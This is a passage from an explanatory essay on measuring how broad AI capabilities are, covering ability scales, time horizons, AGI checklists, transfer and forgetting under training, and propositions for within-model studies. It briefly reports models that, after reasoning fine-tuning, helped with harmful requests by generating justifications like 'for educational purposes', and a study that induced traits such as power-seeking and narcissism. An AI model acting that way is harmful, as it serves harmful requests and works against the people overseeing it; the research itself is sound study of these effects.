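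The scales also have some predictive value. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would get a question right, using the 18 grades and a measure of how easy the question is to guess. They tested it on benchmarks left out of its training. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time. A language model trained to make the same prediction from the text of the question did so 69 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

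Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities. Among the 15 models in the study, larger ones knew more, while models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, at picking out relevant information and at social understanding. The finding about social understanding rests on only about 300 questions. All 15 models are now old, and even so the study had too few hard questions for the best of them, so some of their ability scores lie above the top level and were estimated by extending the curve.

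Comparing abilities within a profile requires more than a good scale for each one. A 4 in logic and a 3 in law form a real gap only if the levels mean the same thing on both scales. Zhou and colleagues connect them through a rule of thumb about how many people in the world could answer a question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the connection explicit:

L = −log_B(p)

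Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the factor by which this share falls from one level to the next. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 can answer a level-3 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level-4 question. The paper estimates p by prompting a language model to adjust for differences between populations, such as schooling, age and health. Mistakes in those estimates can look like unevenness in the model being tested. If B is 10 and the estimated share for every law question is ten times too high, each question's level will be 1 too low, and every model will appear one level weaker in law than it is.

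How even a model's abilities appear also depends on the success rate required. Suppose that a model has an ability of 4 on two scales, meaning that it succeeds 50 per cent of the time at level 4, but the slope in the S-shaped formula is 4 on the first scale and 1 on the second. Its success rate then falls more steeply on the first scale, and it succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time up to about level 3.5 there but only up to about level 1.8 on the second. The model therefore looks very uneven if 90 per cent success is required, even though its abilities are equal by the 50 per cent standard. In the study, the curves for attention were steep, while those for knowledge of the social sciences were much flatter.

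Zhou and colleagues do not reduce the profile to a single number for breadth. They give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, which should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would predict success, since the system's average ability of 2.25 is well above the task's average demand of 1.25.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a job may demand a "hidden" capability that an AI system does not reliably have. A profile can reveal such a gap only if it includes a scale for the missing capability. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested covers only text and has no scale for navigation.

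### Time horizons in different fields

The time a task takes people is a simpler common scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses it to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long human professionals take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original set of software and research tasks, which take people from one second to 16 hours. If a model had a horizon of two hours in programming and two minutes in using a web browser, readers could understand the gap without knowing how either test was scored.

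METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at different absolute levels. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the headline figure is a poor guide to a model's breadth.

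Even tasks that involve only a computer can give very different horizons. Epoch AI's *Where Is My Ten Minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a set of simple tasks done with a mouse and keyboard. People took a median of about 112 seconds, and the best systems at the time completed little more than 40 per cent of the tasks, which suggests a horizon of less than two minutes for this kind of work. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read. The OSWorld score is out of date, but the example shows that the same model's horizon could be seconds or days long, depending on the choice of tasks.

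If a model has a separate horizon for each field, it can handle jobs in every field only up to the shortest horizon. An average would hide this limit. If the horizons are two minutes, two hours and two days, the two-day horizon largely determines the average, even though the model fails most three-minute jobs in its weakest field.

Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues note that ten easy additions take longer than one and give more chances to make a mistake, but require no more skill in arithmetic, so they grade length separately. A model that works steadily through long, simple jobs would have a long horizon in fields where such jobs are common and a short one in fields where the work is brief but hard.

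How broad a model appears also depends on which humans it is compared with. METR explains that its horizons are closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do than to what an experienced insider could. If insiders in one field were five times as fast as newcomers, a horizon of eight hours by newcomers' times would be about an hour and a half by insiders' times. If insiders in another field were hardly faster than newcomers, switching to insiders' times would create a gap between the two fields without any change in the model.

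### A human checklist for one system

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and an AGI would score 100.

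| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, so its profile was very uneven by this standard. Both models have since been replaced, and the scores don't show what current models can do.

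Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use a theory of how people differ from one another as a checklist for a single system. The checklist is sensible because it makes evaluators look at many kinds of ability, not just those that AI companies like to advertise. But a structure based on differences between people is not evidence of how one model's skills are organised.

The list could also have blind spots because it comes from factor analysis, which leaves out anything that nearly all adults do equally well, however important it is. A machine might lack such an ability. An AI system can fail at an ordinary job because it lacks some hidden capability, and that capability may well be of this kind.

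The scale is anchored to a well-educated adult, but a model's score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to emphasise breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 90 per cent (36 out of 40) if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, but 30 per cent (15 out of 50) if only vision, speed and the three kinds of memory did.

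Adding up the ability scores is only one way to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which suggests that the lowest score should matter most. If the lowest score set the overall result, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, because neither could store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the strict reading, which requires a system to match the adult on every ability, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass.

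Evaluators also have to decide what help a system may use. A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier work, and one that remembers facts badly can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of breadth. An employer who cares only about finished work might reasonably count them as part of a system's ability, since people also use notebooks and libraries. Hendrycks and colleagues' objection is stronger when a workaround fails on longer tasks, which they expect for work that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

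Different graders can reach different totals, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact test, but it also makes comparisons between models less precise. A difference of a few points between two assessments might come from the graders.

### Levels of breadth

Other schemes use levels instead of percentages. The "Levels of AGI" that Morris and others proposed in 2023 separate depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth across tasks, as Krakauer describes. The performance levels are human percentiles, so their meaning depends on which humans one counts, as with the human baselines for AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The scheme can rate a system high on depth and low on breadth, which a single ranking cannot do, but someone still has to choose which tasks count towards breadth.

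Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a range from agents built for one task to general-purpose agents that can move between fields. They distinguish generality from the complexity of an agent's goals. A program that plays Go at a superhuman level pursues a complex goal in one narrow field, while a simple assistant might handle many kinds of easy request. They define the levels of generality by describing in words what agents do. This suits a regulator who needs a few broad categories, but two assessors could easily disagree about an agent near the boundary between two levels.

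They also cite a more measurable definition, in which breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. If the standard is 4 points out of 10, GPT-5 reaches it on eight of the ten abilities above and GPT-4 on four. At 5 points, GPT-5 reaches it on five and GPT-4 on two. At 9 points, GPT-5 reaches it on three and GPT-4 on none. GPT-5 is broader than GPT-4 at all three standards, so that comparison is fairly safe, but whether GPT-5 counts as broad depends on the standard chosen.

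## Testing whether skills move together within one model

To find out whether the skills of one model move together, researchers have to start from that model and change something inside it. They have four main ways of doing so:

| Design | What it can establish | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Train a copy on one domain and test it on others | How that training affects each other task | Changes that almost any training causes, such as learning the required answer format |
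| Test saved versions from a single training run | Which scores rise and fall together as the model learns | Nearly every score rises with more training |
| Compare many variants of one base model | How the changes in different skills are related across those variants | The choice of variants, since some training data help or harm everything |
| Damage one component and test every task | Which tasks depend on that component | Damage can disrupt the whole network, whatever the component normally does |

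Only training on one domain measures transfer directly. Its results fit in a table with a row for each trained skill i and a column for each tested skill j, where each cell is

Dᵢⱼ = score on j after changing i − score on j before

The cells with i = j hold the direct effects, and the others hold the side effects. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) uses the same calculation for language models that imitate pupils who lack a particular skill. The calculation works equally well for damage.

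### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a freely available model, only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples were solutions that a larger model had written and that reached the correct final answer. They trained another copy on the same problems with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

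| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Truthfulness (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

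The two copies improved by similar amounts in competition mathematics. Outside mathematics, the reinforcement learning copy improved on all eight tests, while the supervised copy improved on two and got worse on six.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index, which divides the average gain on other tests by the average gain in mathematics. They express each gain as a proportion of the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the index. ACPBench accounts for 87 per cent of the reinforcement learning copy's total gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. Calculated with this formula, the index is about 84 with all four tests (the paper prints 79.6) but 15 without ACPBench. A second supervised copy, which learned from shorter solutions, has the highest index in the comparison, 741.5, mainly because its mathematics scores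 barely improved.

The scores in points are more informative, though the ACPBench result is doubtful even in points. Its score rose by more than 54 points under every kind of training, which may only mean that the base model had not given its answers in the form the test required.

Huan and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because it changes the model's internal activity more. On mathematics questions, the average activity moved 19.2 units in the supervised copy and 8.5 in the other copy. But on tests that need little reasoning, where the supervised copy lost most, the activity moved almost equally in both (38.2 and 36.9 units). The supervised copy averaged 21.1 on those tests and the other copy 53.2, so the size of the movement cannot explain the difference in scores.

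### Longer training and what carries over

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the supervised part of the experiment on the same base model with 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they also found weak transfer and some losses. They then continued training. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first but recovered, and after eight passes they were higher than before training. Coding rose from 37.5 to 55.1, graduate-level science from 44.1 to 63.3, and following instructions from 64.2 to 68.9.

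A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training in mathematics did little for coding, so the claim about transfer should include the amount of training.

Ren and colleagues also trained copies on different data to see what was carrying over. All the scores below are for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
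| Mathematics with long written reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same problems with only the final summary and answer | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| A simple arithmetic game with long written reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

The game contains very little mathematics, yet training on it helped more than training on real problems with the reasoning removed. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up general working habits, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. That seems right, and it fits their experiment with coding problems. A copy trained on coding with long reasoning scored 60.3 in competition mathematics, gaining 89 per cent as much as a copy trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics produced 60 per cent of the coding gain that came from training on coding.

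This is strong transfer, but the base model had not yet been trained to reason at length. A habit can help a model in every subject when the model first learns it, then bring no further gains. Today's leading models already reason at length, so more mathematics training might help their coding much less.

The results also depended on the base model and the data. Smaller models often imitated the length of the reasoning without getting much better. Training on NuminaMath, a widely used set of mathematics solutions, reduced the coding score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 37.5 to 20.4 and did not improve its mathematics.

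### Uneven transfer between domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other domains, but performance at solving logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables improved mainly after training on the same kind of problem.

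Their explanation is that a base model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice helps it use what it has learned. It has been trained on far fewer logic puzzles, so it still has to learn that skill. They did not vary the base models' training data, so this remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why training on other domains raised scores much less on hard mathematics and coding tests than on easy tests in the same subjects.

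For each copy, Cheng and colleagues reported the saved version with the best average over all their test tasks. This favours versions that did well outside their own domain, so transfer probably looks stronger, and forgetting weaker, than if they had chosen each version by its results in its own domain alone.

Even within one domain, the choice of problems matters. When Cheng and colleagues used only the harder mathematics problems instead of the full mixture, the AIME score was higher (21.7 versus 15.8), but the score on HumanEval, the test of short programming tasks, was lower (73.1 versus 82.3).

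*When Domains Interact* (2026) found the same divide between domains. Training on logic problems brought accuracy on a logic test to about 97 per cent, while training on other domains mostly left it near 30 per cent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse.

These patterns are evidence against the simplest shared-mechanism explanation, in which any effective reasoning practice improves one mechanism and every task gains in proportion to its loading. They fit sampling or process overlap better, because both allow some tasks to share more with the trained task than others do. Parallel investment alone cannot explain why training in one domain produced gains in another, unless those gains came from something other than skill.

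Answer format can change a model's scores even when its skills stay the same. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a base model trained on code began to format its answers to other questions in ways that the scoring program could not read, so its scores dropped even where it may have known the answer. Learning the format can also raise scores, and *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that rewards jumped early in training for this reason. It also reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8 per cent, although the models did poorly at the games. If the models learned little about the games, the gain in algebra is unlikely to have come from skill at games.

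Researchers can check for this by training another copy of the model for just as long on material that teaches the format and little else. Any gain beyond that copy's is better evidence of transfer.

### Forgetting and the choice of training method

Training can also weaken skills it does not cover, which researchers call forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent, but the model no longer followed instructions about how to lay out its answers. A user who needs a correct answer in a particular layout could be worse off.

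Reinforcement learning causes forgetting too. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained models to act in simulated environments. After reinforcement learning on an online shopping task, success on a set of household tasks fell by 58.1 per cent. After training on the puzzle game Sokoban, success on the shopping task fell by 56.4 per cent. Although supervised fine-tuning caused forgetting in Huan and colleagues' experiment, using it before the reinforcement learning here reduced these losses to 22.4 and 11.2 per cent.

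Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both use the same mathematics problems, but the method may matter less than whose answers the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains it to imitate answers from another source. According to a review of earlier work in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), supervised fine-tuning causes less forgetting when the examples are close to the model's own output. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes the effects of both methods on earlier abilities as not fully understood.

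Ren and colleagues' results show that supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause broad forgetting. The experiment did not include a copy trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not show that supervised fine-tuning transfers as well. As fine-tuning improved the models' reasoning, it also made them more likely to help with harmful requests, sometimes after generating a justification such as "for educational purposes".

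If a model gets worse at one skill after training only on another, that does not prove the two skills compete for space inside the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains together, the result on each domain was at least as good as the result of training on that domain alone. If the skills had been competing strongly, adding 15,000 problems from other domains should have done some harm. Much of the forgetting probably comes from a lack of practice during the new training, at least for these six domains.

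### Following one training run

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing every checkpoint gives a series of scores for a single model as it develops.

It is hard to test whether skills move together during training because nearly all of them improve. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a small Hindi model whose scores on most of ten benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5 with the number of training steps. The developers then dropped benchmarks that were noisy or did not track training progress. That is sensible for monitoring a model, but a factor analysis of the remaining benchmarks would be bound to find a shared trend.

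A shared trend can create a near-perfect correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose two scores each rise steadily by 40 points during training, and that each also fluctuates independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. A steady 40-point rise has a standard deviation of 40/√12, or about 11.5 points, so the correlation across checkpoints is

r = 11.5² / (11.5² + 3²) ≈ 0.94

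If one subtracts the trend, as Schmiedek and colleagues did with their participants' practice gains, the correlation falls to zero.

But if a shared mechanism makes all the scores rise, detrending removes its main effect. The fluctuations that remain may also be mostly measurement error. A model that gets half of 1,000 questions right has a random error of about 1.6 points. If its real ability in each of two skills fluctuates by 1 point, a perfect correlation between them would appear as only 0.29, which is the real variance divided by the total variance, 1 / (1 + 2.5).

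In Ren and colleagues' experiment, some scores moved together in a way that a steady trend cannot explain. Scores on coding, science and following instructions all fell and then recovered as training on mathematics continued. Over the same period, the model's answers became very long and then got shorter, and the longest answers tended to come with the lowest scores. A single change in how the model worked may therefore have affected many tests at once. That would be real covariation within one model, but poor evidence that the tests draw on a common skill.

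The data for a proper study exist. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six open models, 467 in all, and up to six benchmarks. It was designed to make model testing more efficient and stable, not to find which skills fluctuate together.

### Comparing variants of one base model

A researcher can also train many copies of one base model differently and calculate correlations between skills across the copies. The copies start out identical, with the same size and the same initial training text.

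Ren and colleagues' published scores are enough for a very small calculation of this kind. For each of three base models, they report the original and four copies trained on different mathematics data. With one test each for mathematics (MATH500), coding, science and following instructions, there are six correlations per base model:

| Correlation across the five versions | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
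|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics and science | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics and instructions | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Coding and science | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Coding and instructions | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Science and instructions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

All eighteen correlations are positive, so each base model has its own positive manifold on these tests. But five versions are far too few to estimate a correlation well, and the same four datasets appear in every column. One of them, NuminaMath, harmed most of the skills. Without it, the correlation between mathematics and coding in Qwen3-14B remains 0.90, but the correlation between mathematics and following instructions falls from 0.48 to −0.06. Part of the manifold therefore comes from the difference between good and bad training data.

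Correlations across variants also miss some kinds of transfer. Suppose a researcher trains 20 copies, each on a different task, and every copy gains 20 points on its own task and 5 on each of the other 19. Every kind of training helps every task, yet the correlation between any two tasks across the copies is −1/19, or about −0.05. This is because the calculation subtracts each task's average gain, which removes the 5 points that all the copies share and leaves only each copy's advantage at its own task. So researchers need to report the gains as well as the correlations.

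Pooling variants of several base models causes the opposite problem, because differences between the base models can make all the scores correlate. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats the base model as a common cause of benchmark scores and controls for it before looking for relations between underlying abilities.

The closest study of correlations between skills under controlled training is *The Magic Correlations* (2026) by Fan, Paparas and colleagues. They trained nine small models of the same size on different mixtures of text, for the same amount of training, then repeated this at a larger size. Each model was trained from scratch, so the study compares separate models rather than variants of one. But differences in size or amount of training can't explain correlations among the models at each size.

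Across 20 benchmarks, tests meant to measure the same skill often did not correlate positively. For both the smaller and the larger models, the average correlation was negative among commonsense tests and among tests of word and sentence meaning. Among science tests, it was 0.24 for the smaller models and 0.50 for the larger ones. With nine models, a single correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.87, so the apparent increase with size is uncertain.

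Fan and colleagues describe the negative correlations as competition between benchmarks. Range restriction is another possible explanation, since models with equal size and training probably differ little in overall ability. Either way, the result fits the idea that much of the general factor across ordinary models comes from differences in size and amount of training.

### Three factors in how models tend to behave

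The closest thing to a within-person factor analysis of AI models concerns behaviour rather than skill. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied propensities, which are tendencies such as flattering the user, taking risks or seeking power. They tried to increase 24 of these, one at a time, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

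The researchers used up to four methods to change a trait in each model. They told the model in its instructions to show the trait, gave it eight examples to read before each question, fine-tuned it on 50 examples, or used reinforcement learning with a reward for showing the trait. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned models in the opposite direction. Another AI model then scored the answers for every trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Excluding attempts that failed to change the intended trait left 89, 75 and 73 variants of the three models.

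Each model in this design corresponds to a person in the COGITO study, and its variants correspond to days of testing. The factor analysis covered 19 traits and was separate for each model, so differences between the models could not create the factors. Before it, Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average change for each method, which has much the same purpose as detrending. They kept three factors, which together accounted for about half the variance:

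| Traits with the strongest loadings | Loadings |
|---|---|
| Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, liking risk | 0.86, 0.85, 0.83 |
| Agreeableness, caring about the user, punitiveness | 0.88, 0.83, −0.68 |
| Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | 0.92, 0.78, 0.75 |

To compare factors from different models, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a test or trait has loading a in one model and b in another,

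φ = sum of ab / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Each factor in each model had a coefficient of at least 0.92 with the average of the other two models. In shuffled data, 95 per cent of the coefficients were below 0.58.

This agreement between models is striking because people's internal structures differed a great deal in the COGITO study. But it could arise because two of the three models are versions of the same one, and all three received the same examples and had the same AI judge. An example answer written to show narcissism will probably also show some love of risk, so the three factors could partly describe the examples rather than the models. Hunter and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two.

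The number of factors is also less certain than the agreement. Parallel analysis supported three for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when it was limited to the fine-tuned variants that increased a trait (14 to 18 per model). The variants are not independent, because several target the same trait by different methods. In Qwen3.5-9B, 41 of the 89 variants used only instructions or examples and did not change the model's parameters. The factor analysis rotated the factors in a way that spreads variance among them, which could have split a general factor if there was one.

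The factors do not reliably predict what happens when someone trains a particular trait. A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, but under fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B was only weakly correlated (0.18) with the effect of B on A. Some effects were also the opposite of what one would expect from people. Fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

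The side effects also depended on the training method. The side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 with those of the same fine-tuning on the other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning on the same model. Much of the change did not depend on the chosen trait. The average side effects of the other fine-tuning runs correlated at 0.58 with those of a given run. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared change moved the model back towards its base version.

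None of this shows how skills are related. A model that becomes more agreeable hasn't become better or worse at anything, and agreeableness can't be scored by counting correct answers. Propensities are also much easier to change than skills. An instruction can make a model boastful at once, but telling it to be good at algebra won't teach it mathematics it never learned. Hunter and colleagues have shown that the design works, but nobody seems to have applied it to skills at the same scale.

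### Damaging components

Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does partly by studying patients with injuries to it. Researchers can study a language model in a similar way by switching off some of its parts, which is called ablation, and recording which tasks it does worse on. If ablating one set of parts harms one skill more than another, and ablating a different set does the reverse, as some brain injuries do, that would show that the two skills depend partly on different components.

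*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ablates (removes) model components and compares the resulting errors with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. It also tests steering, which shifts the model's internal activity without removing anything. The effects of steering carried over well to different tasks, while the effects of ablation depended more on the data used in the experiment. A map of skills based on one kind of damage may therefore not hold for other tests.

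Damaging a component can also harm performance for reasons unrelated to its usual function. The most common ablation sets a unit's activity to zero, a value the rest of the network may never normally receive. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) applies this objection to earlier claims about a "language network" inside models. Removing the supposed language units harmed performance, but some of them may have been units with extreme activity, whose removal would disrupt almost any ability. The paper also criticises another study for not checking whether the damage harmed language more than other abilities.

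If damaging part of a model weakens many skills at once, that is only weak evidence that the skills share a mechanism. A loss limited to certain skills is more informative, especially if removing the same number of similarly active units elsewhere leaves those skills intact. Even then, a component that many tasks need cannot explain the general factor across models if it works equally well in every model.

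These studies look for the components behind particular abilities. They do not report how losses on many skills correlate across many damaged copies of a model, so they provide no factor structure to compare with the one found across models.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured how skills vary together within individual models and compared the result with the general factor across models on the same tasks. Such a study would be practical with small open models.

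The tasks could be the 19 in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which have an average correlation of 0.64 across models. The lowest correlation is 0.11, between judging statements about sport and a puzzle about who is lying. The highest is 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list. This range is useful because if all the correlations were about the same, there would be little pattern for the correlations within one model to match. Each task should have at least 1,000 questions, and the researchers should leave out tasks on which a base model scores close to guessing or full marks.

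Researchers could create the variants using 40 narrow sets of training data, none of which contains the test questions. The sets should cover different subjects but have similar amounts and quality of data, because differences in quality alone would create a general factor. Training on each set separately with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would give 80 kinds of variant per base model, about as many as Hunter and colleagues had. Training each kind three times and averaging the results would reduce the effect of luck. Researchers would need at least five base models from different developers to see whether the structure differs from model to model, as it did from person to person in the COGITO study.

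Every base model also needs some copies trained for the same time on neutral material. The researchers would subtract the average change for each training method before calculating correlations. That average includes any benefit that all kinds of training share, so they should publish it next to the change in the neutral copies. They should also count unreadable answers separately and check whether answer length explains the changes.

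The comparison across models would use the same questions and at least 100 models, with no more than one from each base model. One version should control for the computing power used in training, so the researchers can see how much of the factor comes from scale.

Researchers could compare the within-model and between-model structures using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Schmiedek and colleagues did with people. Its value depends on the number of tasks and variants, so they would have to simulate 80 variants that follow the between-model structure to see how much divergence arises by chance. Tucker's coefficient would separately show whether the general factor has similar loadings in both structures.

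A prediction test would be easier to interpret. For each variant, the researchers would hide the change on one task and predict it from the changes on the other 18, using weights from either the correlations across models or other variants of the same base model. They would compare both predictions with a guess that the task changed by its average amount. To keep the test fair, the variants that supply the weights should have different training data from the one being predicted.

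If the weights estimated across models predicted about as well as those from the model's own variants, the general factor would be a fair guide to how that model's skills change together. If the cross-model weights predicted no better than the simple guess, as happened with people's daily fluctuations, the factor would be useful for ranking models but not for predicting how training will change one of them.
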